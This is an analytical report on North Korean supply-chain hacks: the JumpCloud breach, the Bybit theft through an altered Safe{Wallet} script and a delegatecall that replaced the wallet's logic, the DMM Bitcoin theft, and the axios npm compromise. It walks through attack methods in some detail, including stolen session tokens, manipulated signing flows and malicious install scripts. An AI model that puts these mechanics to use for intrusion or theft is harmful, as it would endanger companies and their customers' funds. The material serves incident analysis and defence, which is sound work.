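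Mandiant's staff gave reporters different accounts of what the hackers took. Austin Larsen told Dark Reading that in at least one case the hackers had succeeded in "gathering credentials from priority targets". A few days later, his colleague Mark Golembiewski, who managed the response, told Cybersecurity Dive that Mandiant had not observed any data theft. They may have been talking about different victims, or Golembiewski may not have counted credentials as data. Larsen's statement is more informative because he was reporting something Mandiant had found. Mandiant could have missed other thefts because the hackers had been deleting files on the machines. The hackers probably took working credentials from at least one company.

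JumpCloud audited its whole database and says it has "extremely high confidence" that its list of fewer than ten devices is complete. The list covers only machines that received a command through JumpCloud. A hacker with stolen passwords could have gone on to a customer's other computers or online accounts without using JumpCloud again, and JumpCloud's database would have no record of it.

### How much the early alert helped

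JumpCloud raised its first alert about three days after the phishing, whereas the hackers had probably been inside 3CX for nearly a year before anyone caught them. JumpCloud's response was also thorough by the standards of these cases. But the hackers needed only two days to queue a job. They had backdoors on the software company's Macs by June 28, and JumpCloud, which spent the following week rebuilding its own systems, did not discover the hackers' commands until July 5. During that week, the hackers were establishing themselves in its customers' systems.

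The early alert may still have limited the damage. Phan treats the small number of victims as a sign that the attack was "extremely targeted". It surely was, but the hackers had also lost the engineer's account on June 23, and with another month inside they might have picked more customers. If the queued job already contained the orders, the hackers had chosen their victims within two days of getting in, which suggests that they knew beforehand which of JumpCloud's customers they wanted.

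Axios' *North Korean hackers linked to U.S. IT firm breach* (2023) notes that North Korea's supply-chain attacks had not yet matched the scale of the SolarWinds hack, which affected about 100 companies. But the number of victims is a poor measure of success for thieves who are targeting a few particular companies.

On June 23 an alert led JumpCloud to notice that an engineer's account was behaving oddly. The hackers had already used the account to schedule a job, which the alert did not show and which revoking the login would not stop. Once the job started on June 27, JumpCloud could have found the harm most quickly by comparing the commands in its commands framework with what customers had requested. The company has since been working to tie any access to data that could affect customers' devices to a customer request. It also requires more than one person to authorise such access, and is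 replacing static credentials with temporary ones.

### An address in Pyongyang

Hackers in North Korea usually hide their location by connecting through relay computers they control and a commercial VPN. UNC4899's VPN sometimes failed, or its operators neglected to use it, and Mandiant saw them connect to one of their relays directly from an internet address in the Ryugyong-dong district of Pyongyang. It also saw them log in to a Pyongyang address from another machine they used. Mandiant took the connection for a slip because it was brief.

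An internet address is often weak evidence of who is behind an attack, since anyone can rent or break into a server in another country. A North Korean address is much stronger evidence because the country has only about a thousand public addresses and the state decides who may use them. Another group would have needed control of a computer in Pyongyang to fake the connection.

Because the address points only to a country, investigators relied on the hackers' tools, servers and habits to identify the team within it. The hackers had reused a web domain from an earlier attack linked to North Korea, according to CyberScoop's *Latest North Korean hack targeting cryptocurrency shows troubling evolution, experts say*. CrowdStrike attributed both the JumpCloud and 3CX attacks to a group it calls Labyrinth Chollima, while Mandiant attributes them to separate groups.

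SentinelOne had attributed the attack to North Korea four days before Mandiant published, using only the list of IP addresses and domains that JumpCloud had released. One of those addresses was connected to a domain in a warning that GitHub had just issued about North Korean hackers. SentinelOne cautioned that another address on the list belonged to a shared server hosting many unrelated websites, and that the resemblance between the hackers' domain names was not strong evidence by itself.

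### Were the targets cryptocurrency firms?

The one victim of the JumpCloud attack whose case is public was a software company, although news reports usually describe the attack as an attempt to reach cryptocurrency companies. SC Media describes the victim as a provider of software as a service, meaning programs that customers use over the internet.

The most direct support for the usual description of the attack is a Reuters report by Bing and Satter (2023), in which two people familiar with the matter said that the JumpCloud clients the hackers targeted were cryptocurrency companies. The report doesn't name either source and the companies have not come forward, so outsiders can't check the claim.

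Mandiant, which had investigated the breach of at least one victim, agreed. It told Axios that the hackers had probably used JumpCloud to reach its cryptocurrency customers, and Larsen later described the targets as "a narrow set of downstream cryptocurrency customers". Mandiant based this partly on UNC4899's specialisation in cryptocurrency. But it had identified the group partly from what the hackers were after at the victim, so that specialisation is not fully independent evidence of what they wanted there.

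GitHub's warning offers some outside support. The hackers it described were trying to trick employees into running malicious code, and many of their targets worked in cryptocurrency, blockchain or online gambling. The servers shared between that campaign and the JumpCloud attack suggest that the same people were involved, but SentinelOne could not tell whether the two were a single operation.

Later summaries add little. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of IT company as part of a supply-chain attack* (2023), an entry in a public list of state-sponsored hacks, repeats that the customers were in the cryptocurrency industry. It classifies the attack as "Financial Theft", though its description doesn't mention any theft.

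The software company may not be an exception. Mandiant told Dark Reading that the group was after companies with "cryptocurrency verticals", which would include a software firm with a product for cryptocurrency businesses. Many companies in the industry sell software and hold very little money. Mandiant also expected the group to keep going after both the industry's people and "the software solutions they use", so the hackers may have targeted the company to reach its customers.

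In that case, the hackers might have been trying to use the software company as the next supplier in a cascading compromise. As far as Mandiant could tell, they did not succeed. Golembiewski said there was "no evidence to suggest cascading compromise". JumpCloud itself was breached through phishing rather than through a supplier, so on the public evidence the attack involved one fewer compromised supplier than the 3CX attack.

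Cryptocurrency was very probably the aim. That every affected customer was a cryptocurrency company rests on two anonymous sources and Mandiant's brief descriptions.

### The two thefts

As of late July 2023, Mandiant had found no successful cryptocurrency thefts among the victims it could see, though it acknowledged that it could not see all of them. Larsen told Dark Reading that the hackers were mainly collecting credentials and information for future break-ins, so any theft might come much later and look like a separate attack.

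The following March, the United Nations panel found that the intrusion had led to two thefts worth about $147.5 million. The Record's *UN probing 58 alleged crypto heists by North Korea worth $3 billion* does not name the two victims, but it lists 13 of the 17 thefts from 2023 that the panel was investigating. Two of the listed thefts took place on July 22, less than a month after the hackers reached JumpCloud's customers. The victims were two cryptocurrency payment processors, Alphapo, which lost $110 million, and CoinsPaid.

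CoinsPaid puts its loss at $37.3 million. Added to Alphapo's, that makes $147.3 million, and no other two thefts on the list from after the JumpCloud attack come as close to the panel's total. The match is only suggestive, because the panel's own figure for CoinsPaid was $44 million, which would make the sum too high, and because four thefts are missing from the list.

If CoinsPaid was one of the two, its own account of the theft is hard to reconcile with the panel's. Hackers had been trying to get into the company since March 2023, three months before the phishing at JumpCloud. In June and July, fake recruiters offered its employees salaries of up to $24,000 a month. One employee answered what looked like a job offer from the exchange Crypto.com and opened a test assignment containing malicious code, which stole the keys the computer used to connect to CoinsPaid's systems. The hackers then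 sent withdrawal requests that the company's hot wallets accepted as genuine. CoinsPaid says the hackers never obtained the wallets' private keys.

CoinsPaid says that during the fake interviews, the recruiters tried to get candidates to install either the JumpCloud agent or a special program for a technical task. CoinsPaid does not explain what the agent was for, but anyone who controls a JumpCloud account can send commands to the computers enrolled in it. A candidate who installed an agent tied to the hackers' account would have given them control of the computer, even if nobody had ever broken into JumpCloud.

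The panel may have had evidence that neither it nor CoinsPaid published, or it may have counted the theft because JumpCloud came up in the investigation. Alphapo could also have been a JumpCloud victim even if CoinsPaid was not. Judging by the public evidence, the hackers probably stole credentials through JumpCloud, but only the panel's claim links those credentials to any particular theft.

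## Safe{Wallet} and Bybit: changing what the key holders saw

On February 21, 2025, UNC4899, the hackers behind the JumpCloud attack, stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. They changed Safe{Wallet}, the website where Bybit's executives approved transfers out of a cold wallet. Three executives thought they were approving a routine transfer, but they signed a transaction that gave the hackers control of the wallet. There is public evidence for nearly every step of this attack, from the compromise of the supplier to the theft of the money, unlike the thefts that the United Nations panel linked to JumpCloud.

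Safe's wallet software has two parts. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain, hold the money and check signatures. A website lets key holders propose a transfer, read it and collect each other's signatures. The hackers altered the website but not Safe's contracts.

### A developer's Mac and a 12-hour pass

The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* summarises what Safe and its investigators at Mandiant found. On February 4, a Safe developer downloaded a Docker project to a Mac. Docker packages a program with everything it needs, so someone else can start it with a single command. The project, whose name suggested a stock-investment simulator, contacted a server under a web address registered only two days before. Safe said the developer was one of very few employees with higher access to its systems.

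It is still unclear how the hackers persuaded the developer to run the project. They deleted their malware and the Mac's command history afterwards. In an earlier case, the same group had used Telegram to ask a developer at a cryptocurrency exchange for help fixing a faulty Docker project.

Safe kept its website's files on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out storage and computing power. *Bit ByBit*, a study by the security software company Elastic, reports that the hackers were in Safe's AWS account by February 5. They used session tokens taken from the developer's Mac. CryptoRank reports that Safe required staff to redo MFA every 12 hours, so a stolen token soon stopped working.

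The hackers tried to get around this by registering their own MFA device on the developer's account, which could have let them log in whenever they liked. The attempt failed, which Elastic attributes to AWS rejecting such a change from a temporary session without proof of MFA.

So the hackers had to rely on the developer's own sessions. They were active in the account for about two weeks, far longer than any token lasted, so they must have kept collecting new ones as the developer logged in each day. Safe said they matched their activity to the developer's schedule to avoid attention. They were also most likely to have a working token during those hours.

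The 12-hour limit therefore inconvenienced the hackers but didn't keep them out. It would have worked better against a thief who had copied one token and then lost access to the Mac.

In other ways the hackers were not careful. They connected through a commercial VPN, and their software identified itself to AWS as running on Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing, while the developer worked on a Mac. Someone reading the access logs could have seen the mismatch, but apparently nobody acted on it before the theft.

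### A web page altered for one customer

The hackers spent nearly two weeks looking around Safe's AWS account. On February 18, according to the blockchain security firm CertiK, they put two small programs on the Ethereum blockchain that would run only when called.

The next day the hackers replaced one of the website's JavaScript files. Verichains, a security firm that Bybit hired, timed the change at 15:29 UTC (The Daily Hodl, 2025). From then on, everyone who used Safe{Wallet} received the altered file from Safe's real web address.

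Hacken, another security firm, thinks the hackers wrote the file directly to Safe's AWS storage. That would have bypassed Safe's source code and release process, including any code review. Elastic thinks it is unclear whether the hackers overwrote a single file or rebuilt and republished the site.

The hackers may have had more than one method available. *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}* (adnanthekhan, 2025) reports that the automatic pipeline that publishes the site handled both test versions and the real one without properly separating them. An intruder with one developer's permission to change the code could have captured the pipeline's secrets. This was still possible on February 26, five days after the theft, though there is no sign that the hackers did it.

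The altered code acted only if the visitor was using one of two wallets. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that Sygnia, the security firm investigating for Bybit, identified one as Bybit's and thought the other probably belonged to the hackers. If so, the hackers could have used it to test the code on the live site. The Block had earlier reported signs that a dry run took place two days before the theft.

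The site worked normally for everyone else, so a Safe employee who tested it with an ordinary wallet would have found no fault. Someone could detect the change only by comparing the file with the one Safe had meant to publish. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, happened to save a copy on February 19, which investigators could later check against copies left in the signers' browsers.

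The hackers then had to wait two days for Bybit to use the wallet. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said in a livestream covered by CriptoNoticias that the company topped up its hot wallet from the cold one every two or three weeks. Past transfers are visible on the public ledger, so the hackers could have worked out roughly when the next one was due.

### What the signers saw and what they signed

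The transfer that Bybit planned for February 21 was for about 13,000 ether. Three people had to sign it, and Zhou went last.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) uses the saved file to reconstruct what happened in each signer's browser. When the signer clicked to approve the transfer, the altered code copied Bybit's order and replaced the original with the hackers' order, which the browser sent to the signer's hardware device. After the device returned a signature, the code restored Bybit's order and attached the signature to it.

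The last step hid the hackers' order from the remaining key holders. Safe's server stores a proposed order with the signatures collected so far and shows it to those who have yet to sign. If it had stored the hackers' order, the other two would have seen that order on the website. Instead, they saw the transfer they were expecting, with a colleague's approval already attached.

That approval was a signature on a different order, which a simple calculation would have revealed. Rivas and colleagues conclude that Safe's server didn't do this calculation at the time. Safe has since added the check, and the researchers confirmed that the server now rejects a signature that doesn't match the order. The check might not have saved Bybit, because hackers who controlled the page could have stored their own order on the server and changed how the page displayed it.

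The two orders differed in almost every part that mattered:

| Part of the order | Ordinary ether transfer | What the three executives signed |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Another Bybit wallet | A program the hackers had written |
| Amount of ether | About 13,000 | 0 |
| Attached instructions | None | Run a function named "transfer" |
| Type of operation | Call | Delegatecall |

The hardware devices received the hackers' order, so they could in principle have revealed the attack. Zhou said that his Ledger device did not clearly show the destination, only a block of code, which he checked "not completely in detail". He had also checked that the web address was Safe's official one, but this did not reveal the attack because the hackers had altered the real site.

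Deloitte Tohmatsu, which studied the theft for Japan's financial regulator, puts more of the blame on the signers. It reports in *暗号資産関連業者におけるサイバーセキュリティの課題と対策に関する研究調査* (2026) that the devices displayed the contents of the false transaction and the signers approved it without checking enough. But it also notes that people cannot readily read what a wallet displays for this kind of transaction, which makes blind signing likely.

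These accounts are compatible because some devices can list the parts of a Safe order one by one, while others show only a short fingerprint of it. Rivas and colleagues reproduced the list on a device from another maker, Trezor. The device showed the recipient as a long string of characters and the type of operation as a 1 instead of a 0. A signer who knew what the 1 meant, or who wondered why a 13,000-ether transfer had an amount of zero, could have refused to sign. A signer who saw only a fingerprint would have needed to calculate the right one on another computer and compare the two.

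Even the 1 might not have alarmed an experienced signer at Bybit, because the company's legitimate transfer of another token, mETH, on January 14 had also used a delegatecall.

### How a delegatecall replaced the wallet's rules

The order that the executives signed replaced the program controlling the wallet, which let the hackers take 401,347 ether. Some reports, including CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*, instead describe the hackers as changing the address to which Bybit was sending its ether. That change alone would have got them about 13,000 ether.

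Bybit's wallet on the blockchain was a very short program, called a proxy, that held the money but contained almost no rules. The rules, including the one that required three signatures, were in a longer program written by Safe. The proxy kept this program's address in the first position of its storage, slot 0. Whenever an order arrived, the proxy read the address in slot 0 and ran the code at that address.

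One Ethereum program can run another's code in two ways. In an ordinary call, the other program's code works on that program's own storage. In a delegatecall, the code works on the calling program's storage and can spend the calling program's money. The proxy uses a delegatecall every time it runs Safe's rules, and those rules also let the key holders order a delegatecall to any program they choose.

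The hackers' first program had one working function. They named it "transfer" and gave it the same form as the payment function of ordinary tokens, so a signer who decoded the instructions might have taken it for a token payment of zero. The function made no payment and instead wrote the address supplied as the recipient into slot 0.

When the signed order reached the blockchain, the proxy ran Safe's rules as usual and accepted the three signatures, because three authorised people had signed exactly this order. The order specified a delegatecall to the hackers' program, so the program's "transfer" function ran on the storage of Bybit's wallet and overwrote slot 0. An ordinary call would have overwritten slot 0 of the hackers' program instead and done Bybit no harm.

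Slot 0 now held the address of the hackers' second program, which had functions for withdrawing the wallet's funds. The next time anyone sent the wallet an order, it ran that program instead of Safe's. Bybit's executives still had their keys, but the wallet no longer used the program that checked their signatures.

The hackers submitted the signed order to the blockchain themselves. Safe's contracts accept an order from anyone as long as the signatures are valid. Rivas and colleagues point out that the signatures Safe's server collects are effectively public.

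### Why three signers were no better than one

If three signers each have an even chance of noticing a false order and check it independently, all three will miss it only one time in eight.

Bybit's signers had no such protection, because they all relied on the same file from the same server. Sygnia found the altered code on every computer used to prepare and sign the transaction. The code swapped in the same false transaction in each browser, so all three signatures approved it and the hackers could use them together. A fourth or fifth signer who also trusted the page would have given the hackers another valid signature.

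Intelligent CISO's *How Bybit’s multi-signature crypto wallet was compromised* warns that an organisation that keeps several keys in one place may as well have a single key. Bybit had avoided that mistake, at least to the extent that three different people had to approve each transfer. But spreading out the keys protects against theft of the keys, and the hackers didn't need to steal them.

The signers' devices were their only check that did not depend on the website. Any of the three signers could have delayed the theft by refusing to approve a transaction they couldn't read on the device. Refusing was hardest for Zhou, who signed last, because two colleagues had already approved what seemed to be the same transfer, and their approvals looked like evidence that somebody had checked it.

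### The theft and the clean-up

The hackers took control of the wallet at 14:13:35 UTC, according to the timeline in Netlas' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack & How OSINT Led to Its Attribution*. At 14:15:13 the altered code was gone from Safe's website. The hackers took about 400,000 ether at 14:16:11, so they had restored the clean file before they moved most of the money.

Bybit's chief financial officer telephoned Zhou half an hour after he had signed. By then, anyone who opened Safe{Wallet} to investigate would have received the proper code, which probably helped to mislead early observers. On the day of the theft, the security firm Trail of Bits wrote in *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) that the attackers appeared to have compromised several signers' devices. That was a reasonable guess, since hackers had done this in an earlier theft of $50 million from the lending service Radiant, where infected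 laptops showed a familiar Safe{Wallet} page while the signing devices signed something else.

On February 26, the FBI announced in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) that North Korea had stolen approximately $1.5 billion, and attributed the theft to TraderTraitor. The notice contains no evidence, but other investigators also linked the theft to North Korea. The independent blockchain investigator ZachXBT had already connected it to Lazarus by tracing the stolen funds, and Safe and Mandiant named TraderTraitor after examining the break-in at Safe.

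In early March, Zhou said that more than 77% of the stolen funds were still traceable, 20% had "gone dark" and 3% had been frozen. By then the hackers had converted about 83% into bitcoin and spread it across nearly 7,000 wallets. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that laundering on this scale is slow and expensive, so North Korea ended up with less than $1.5 billion to spend.

### What a laboratory re-creation can show

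Elastic rebuilt the first half of the attack in a laboratory, from the developer's Mac to the altered website. It did not re-create the signing or the blockchain transactions.

For the Mac, Elastic used malware that Unit 42 had recovered and shared with other researchers. The victim runs a working stock-trading tool that normally fetches real market data, but the server it contacts can send hidden instructions instead. These install a second program that repeatedly checks the server for commands. Elastic tried each command, and one copied the Mac's stored passwords and the folders where developers keep their credentials for AWS and other cloud services.

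Elastic also tested a version that ran inside Docker. Programs in a Docker container are supposed to be partly sealed off from the rest of the computer, but this one ran with privileges that let it reach the Mac's own files. Apple's monitoring system cannot detect what happens inside a container, so security software detected only Docker, which developers use every day, opening files that developers often open.

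The experiment makes the published account more believable by showing that attackers can use tools already associated with this group to get from one downloaded program to a company's cloud credentials, without exploiting an unknown flaw in macOS or AWS. It also supports Safe's statement that the hackers worked from live sessions.

Elastic's reproduction of the attack is much weaker evidence of what happened on the developer's Mac. Elastic acknowledges in its list of assumptions that it did not know whether the later stages of the malware were the same as those Unit 42 had found, how the developer had obtained the AWS tokens, what permissions the developer's account had, or which tools the hackers used inside AWS between February 5 and 17. It also did not know what system Safe used to publish its website, so it had to build its own.

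Elastic writes that it "recreated the attack" on the Mac from end to end with "real world payloads". Those payloads came from other attacks by the group, and the hackers had deleted the ones used at Safe. Elastic also used the re-creation to demonstrate its own detection products. Those products may well detect this malware, but Elastic designed the test knowing each step in advance, so it doesn't show that a busy security team at Safe would have caught the malware.

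### Safe, Bybit and the question of blame

Within a week, each company had said its own part of the system was sound. Bybit (2025) announced that its investigators had found no compromise of its infrastructure and had traced the attack to a Safe developer's stolen credentials. Safe agreed that the hackers had got in through a developer's machine. But according to TokenPost, it said its smart contracts were unaffected and that outside researchers had found no vulnerabilities in them or in the website's code.

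CoinDesk's *Bybit and Safe Custody Are at Odds on Who's to Blame* (2025) compared the dispute to one from the previous July, when the exchange WazirX and its wallet supplier, Liminal Custody, blamed each other for a $230 million loss.

Most of what the two companies said can be true at once. Safe's contracts worked as designed, which included running a delegatecall when three key holders approved it. The website's source code could have been free of flaws even though the copy on the server had been altered. The attackers did not need to break into Bybit's computers, because the browsers on them fetched the altered code from a site Bybit had chosen to use.

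Safe's first statement was nonetheless evasive. Safe described a compromised developer machine "resulting in the proposal of a disguised malicious transaction", but did not say that its website had been sending altered code to users for two days. Changpeng Zhao, the former chief executive of Binance, criticized the statement and asked how the hackers had broken into the machine and how they had got past several signers' Ledger devices. Safe answered much of the first question on March 6, when it published Mandiant's preliminary findings.

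An unnamed source told CoinDesk that Bybit could have prevented the theft by not signing blind. Communications of the ACM quotes the same criticism, that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. Safe saw confirming what a transaction will do as an industry-wide problem that educating users can't solve.

Safe has the stronger argument about the individual signers. The devices showed them a string of code, and very few chief executives could have told from it that they were replacing a contract. But Bybit as a company had chosen the wallet, the devices and the procedure, and it could have required someone to decode each order on a separate computer before anybody signed.

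Safe is responsible for the break-in. An attacker with access to one developer's session could change the code that ran in every customer's browser, and Safe's server accepted signatures that did not match the transactions submitted with them. Bybit is responsible for relying on a single web page as the only readable record of what its executives were signing.

### Was Bybit well defended?

Bybit guarded its keys well by the standards of most cryptocurrency firms at the time. It kept the ether in a cold wallet, required three people to move it and used hardware devices. Nobody has reported that the hackers obtained a key.

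Security specialists were more critical. Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, quotes one security firm that called the losses "completely preventable". Charles Guillemet, an executive at Ledger, said that Safe's free tool was better suited to hobbyists than to exchanges with billions in customer deposits. Ledger sells a rival system to companies, so he had an interest in criticising Safe's. Ledger also made the device on which Zhou could not read the destination.

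Safe's chief product officer, Rahul Rumalla, replied that its products were the "treasury backbone" for some of the largest organisations in the business. This fairly answers the charge that only amateurs used Safe, but popularity is weak evidence that a product is secure enough for this purpose. The price is also irrelevant, because a paid service could have failed in the same way if customers had placed the same trust in its web page.

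Rivas and colleagues' more specific criticism is that Safe's contract could do far more than Bybit needed. Bybit's cold wallet only had to send ether and a few tokens to its other wallets, but the contract could also run any program its key holders named. The hackers' order would not have worked on a simpler contract without that feature, and a device could have shown that contract's orders as a plain recipient and amount. Rivas and colleagues work for NCC Group, which sells reviews of such systems, but their argument follows from how the theft worked. However, a mistake in a custom contract could also lose the money, whereas many other users had already tested Safe's.

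Bybit also had some warning. In both the WazirX and Radiant thefts, attackers had misled the signers of a multisignature wallet. In July 2024, Check Point Research had warned that attackers were misusing the Safe function that later carried out the hackers' order at Bybit.

Bybit was well defended against theft of its keys, but poorly defended against attackers who deceived the people holding them. "We should have switched to a better system," Zhou told the New York Times, according to heise online's *Biggest theft in history*, and he said he regretted not having paid more attention to the matter.

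Bybit was better prepared to survive the loss. It held as much as $20 billion in customer deposits, and it covered the missing ether with its own reserves and loans from other firms. The rival exchange Bitget lent it 40,000 ether, worth about $100 million, without interest or collateral. Zhou said that Bybit had processed all withdrawal requests within 12 hours.

### DMM Bitcoin, nine months earlier

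A similar theft in May 2024 put the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin out of business. It lost 4,502.9 bitcoin, then worth $308 million, in the largest cryptocurrency theft of that year. The Record's *FBI attributes largest crypto hack of 2024 to North Korea’s TraderTraitor* reports that the FBI, the US Defense Department and Japan's National Police Agency attributed the theft to TraderTraitor that December. Japanese authorities put the loss at about 48.2 billion yen in the Financial Services Agency's *Alert*.

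Here too the hackers began with a wallet supplier, Ginco, a Tokyo software company that managed DMM's wallet system. In late March 2024, someone posing as a recruiter contacted a Ginco employee on LinkedIn and sent them Python code, supposedly as a job test. The employee copied the code to a personal GitHub page and "was subsequently compromised", according to the FBI, quoted by SecurityWeek.

About two months later, the hackers used stolen session cookies, which hold a browser's session tokens, to impersonate the employee and get into Ginco's unencrypted communications system. In late May they changed a genuine transaction request from a DMM employee. Daum's *North Korean hackers behind $307 million DMM Bitcoin heist, FBI says* adds that they falsified both the amount and the destination.

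The DMM theft closely resembles the Bybit theft. In both cases the hackers deceived one employee of a wallet supplier, used that person's live session to get past the login, and waited for the customer to start a transfer. They then altered the transfer, so the customer's approval process helped them. At DMM they changed the payment itself; Bitcoin has no equivalent of the delegatecall that let them take over Bybit's whole wallet.

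The step between the Ginco breach and the DMM theft is less certain. The agencies say only that the hackers "likely" used their access at Ginco to manipulate the request. They have not explained how a change made there got past DMM's own checks, or what its staff saw when they approved the payment. Ginco described in January 2025 how the hackers had approached its developer, but said that the continuing police investigation limited what it could disclose, according to Trend Micro's *2025年第1四半期の国内セキュリティインシデントを振り返る* (2025). There is no public equivalent of the JavaScript file that the Wayback Machine saved from Safe's website.

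As with Bybit, the customer shared the blame for a theft that began with a break-in at its supplier. Japan's Financial Services Agency found "serious problems" in how DMM managed its system risks and the risk of losing customers' cryptocurrency. The agency told The Record that DMM's first report did not give the specific facts or analyse the root cause. DMM borrowed 55 billion yen to cover the loss and announced in December 2024 that it would close.

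The authorities published the hackers' methods on December 24, six weeks before the break-in at Safe. The full Japanese version of the alert describes attackers who ask a software engineer to help fix a faulty program, infect the engineer's computer when the program runs, and steal the session cookies stored there. It recommends that companies watch for logins through VPN services and logins from software that doesn't match the employee's usual computer. Both signs appeared in Safe's AWS logs in February.

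## Poisoned open-source packages in 2025 and 2026

The code that hackers put on Safe's website did nothing unless the visitor was using one of two wallets. Another North Korean group, which Google calls UNC1069 and Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet, spreads its code as widely as it can by getting it into open-source packages that companies download automatically. It then decides which of the infected computers are worth pursuing.

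### How a package registry spreads code

JavaScript programmers get most of their packages from npm, a public registry. A maintainer releases a new version by logging in or using a saved token, then uploading the files. Anyone can download them straight away. OX Security, which examined one of the 2026 attacks, points out that npm has no meaningful review process to catch malicious uploads.

Each package includes a manifest, a short file listing the other packages, called dependencies, that npm must install with it. A company may be running axios, a library for exchanging data with web servers, without knowing it, because another package it uses depends on axios. StepSecurity counts 240,000 packages and more than 17 million code repositories that depend on axios. Whoever controls the account that publishes axios can send code to any of them that accept new versions automatically.

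Many projects accept new package versions automatically, because a manifest usually gives a range of acceptable versions. The entry "^1.14.0" means version 1.14.0 or any later one below 2.0.0. Programmers use ranges to receive bug fixes without requesting each one. When a computer next installs the project from scratch, npm picks the newest version in the range, which may be only minutes old. A company can prevent this by pinning, which means naming the exact version it wants.

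A manifest can also name a script for npm to run as soon as it has downloaded the package, before anyone has used it. Install scripts have legitimate uses, such as preparing a package for a particular type of computer. They run with the same permissions as the person or program installing the package, so a script on a programmer's laptop can read the files where the programmer keeps passwords and keys. On a build server, it may be able to reach the credentials a company uses to publish its own software.

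An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can compromise a popular package without changing its code, by adding one line to the manifest that lists a second package as a dependency. The attacker wrote this second package, and it contains a malicious install script. Every computer that installs the new version of the popular package will also fetch the attacker's package and run the script.

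### A fake company and a missing update

The axios attack began about two weeks before the poisoned versions appeared, when the attackers approached the project's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. Saayman described the approach in a post-mortem on GitHub, and Solar Designer (2026) copied the main passages to a security mailing list in *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack*.

Someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Saayman. The hackers had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited Saayman to a Slack workspace, a private chat site, whose channels contained what looked like the company's LinkedIn posts. The workspace also had profiles for the company's team and several other open-source maintainers, which Saayman presumes were fake.

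The hackers then scheduled a video meeting on Microsoft Teams, and several people appeared to take part. Saayman saw a message that something on the computer was out of date, assumed it had to do with Teams, and installed the missing item. It was a remote access trojan, a kind of backdoor. Saayman wrote that everything "looked legit and was done in a professional manner".

In April, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the hackers had approached others besides Saayman, including the creators of the packages Lodash and dotenv, the lead maintainer of Fastify, and engineers at the security company Socket. Socket's chief executive, Feross Aboukhadijeh, said that in this campaign the hackers would build rapport over weeks, schedule a call, fake an audio error and offer a "fix".

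Aboukhadijeh also said that once the trojan was on a maintainer's machine, "2FA doesn't matter". The trojan gets around two-factor authentication much as the hackers who breached Safe did, by stealing the maintainer's existing publishing tokens and browser sessions.

Google had already publicly described UNC1069 using this kind of deception against cryptocurrency and AI companies, and Saayman linked to that description in the post-mortem. The group was using a known method on a new kind of victim, who typically has no employer's security team to ask about an odd meeting.

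### Three hours on March 31

At 05:57 UTC on March 30, 2026, the hackers published a package called plain-crypto-js, named to resemble the popular crypto-js. The first version was harmless. Microsoft thinks the hackers released it to give the package a publishing history, so that it would attract less suspicion. The next version, 4.2.1, contained the malicious install script.

At 00:21 the next morning, the hackers used Saayman's account to publish axios 1.14.1, and at about 01:00 they published 0.30.4. They needed two releases because many projects still use the older 0.x series, and a project that accepts updates within one series will not install releases from the other.

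In both releases the hackers changed only the manifest, adding plain-crypto-js as a dependency. Axios never used the package and kept working as before, so a programmer who read or tested the axios code would have found nothing wrong. The best clue was that version 1.14.1 had no record connecting it to its source code. The project's automatic publishing pipeline normally created one for each release.

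The install script checked whether it was running on Windows, macOS or Linux and downloaded a matching backdoor. It then deleted itself and replaced its package's manifest with a clean copy, so anyone who looked at the folder later would have seen a package with no install script.

The backdoor, which Google calls WAVESHAPER.V2, sent the hackers the computer's name, the user's name and a list of running programs. Every 60 seconds it checked their server for instructions. According to Larsen and colleagues, the hackers could use it to look through folders, run commands and start other programs. Neither they nor Microsoft describes it as searching for wallets or passwords on its own, so what it took from a computer depended on the hackers' instructions.

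Outsiders noticed the attack at about 01:00, some 40 minutes after the first release. Several posted warnings on the axios project's GitHub page, but the hackers also controlled Saayman's GitHub account and deleted them. StepSecurity says it reposted its warning after each deletion, about 20 times in all.

A second maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, was the first from the project to respond, but had fewer permissions than the stolen account. According to Datadog Security Labs, DigitalBrainJS therefore couldn't lock the hackers out or stop them from undoing repairs. At 01:38 DigitalBrainJS proposed a change to mark the two versions as unsafe, told the community about the deleted warnings and contacted npm directly. npm removed the poisoned versions at 03:15 and plain-crypto-js at 03:29. People outside the project knew about the malware for more than two of the three hours that npm was distributing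 it.

Nobody has published a count of the infected computers. Microsoft puts axios's normal traffic at 70 million downloads a week, Google at 100 million, and Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* at 300 million. At Google's figure, computers would download axios about 1.8 million times in an average three hours. The number of infections must have been much lower, because many projects ask for an older version and a single build server can download the same package many times a day. Trend Micro saw activity consistent with the malware at organisations in government, finance, healthcare, retail, manufacturing, utilities and other sectors. One poisoned copy ran inside the process that OpenAI uses to sign its apps.

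### Who attacked axios

Google attributed the attack to UNC1069 on the day it happened. It cited the reused malware and VPN machine, along with smaller similarities between the group's old and new tools. Both sent the server the same uncommon browser label, checked for instructions in the same way and saved further malware to the same folders.

Microsoft reached the same conclusion from different evidence. It linked the account that created plain-crypto-js to servers belonging to Sapphire Sleet, its name for the group. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub owns npm, so Microsoft may have been able to see account details that Google could not. Google's John Hultquist still called UNC1069 a "suspected" North Korean group in a statement to The Hacker News (2026). But the attribution is among the better supported in the North Korean cases, because two companies with separate sources of data identified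 the same culprit within about a day.

### Amazon's case for a longer campaign

In late July, Amazon announced that the group that compromised axios had poisoned npm packages at least three times before. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* links the group to a little-known package called typo-crypto, compromised in March 2025, and to two very popular ones, debug and chalk, compromised that September.

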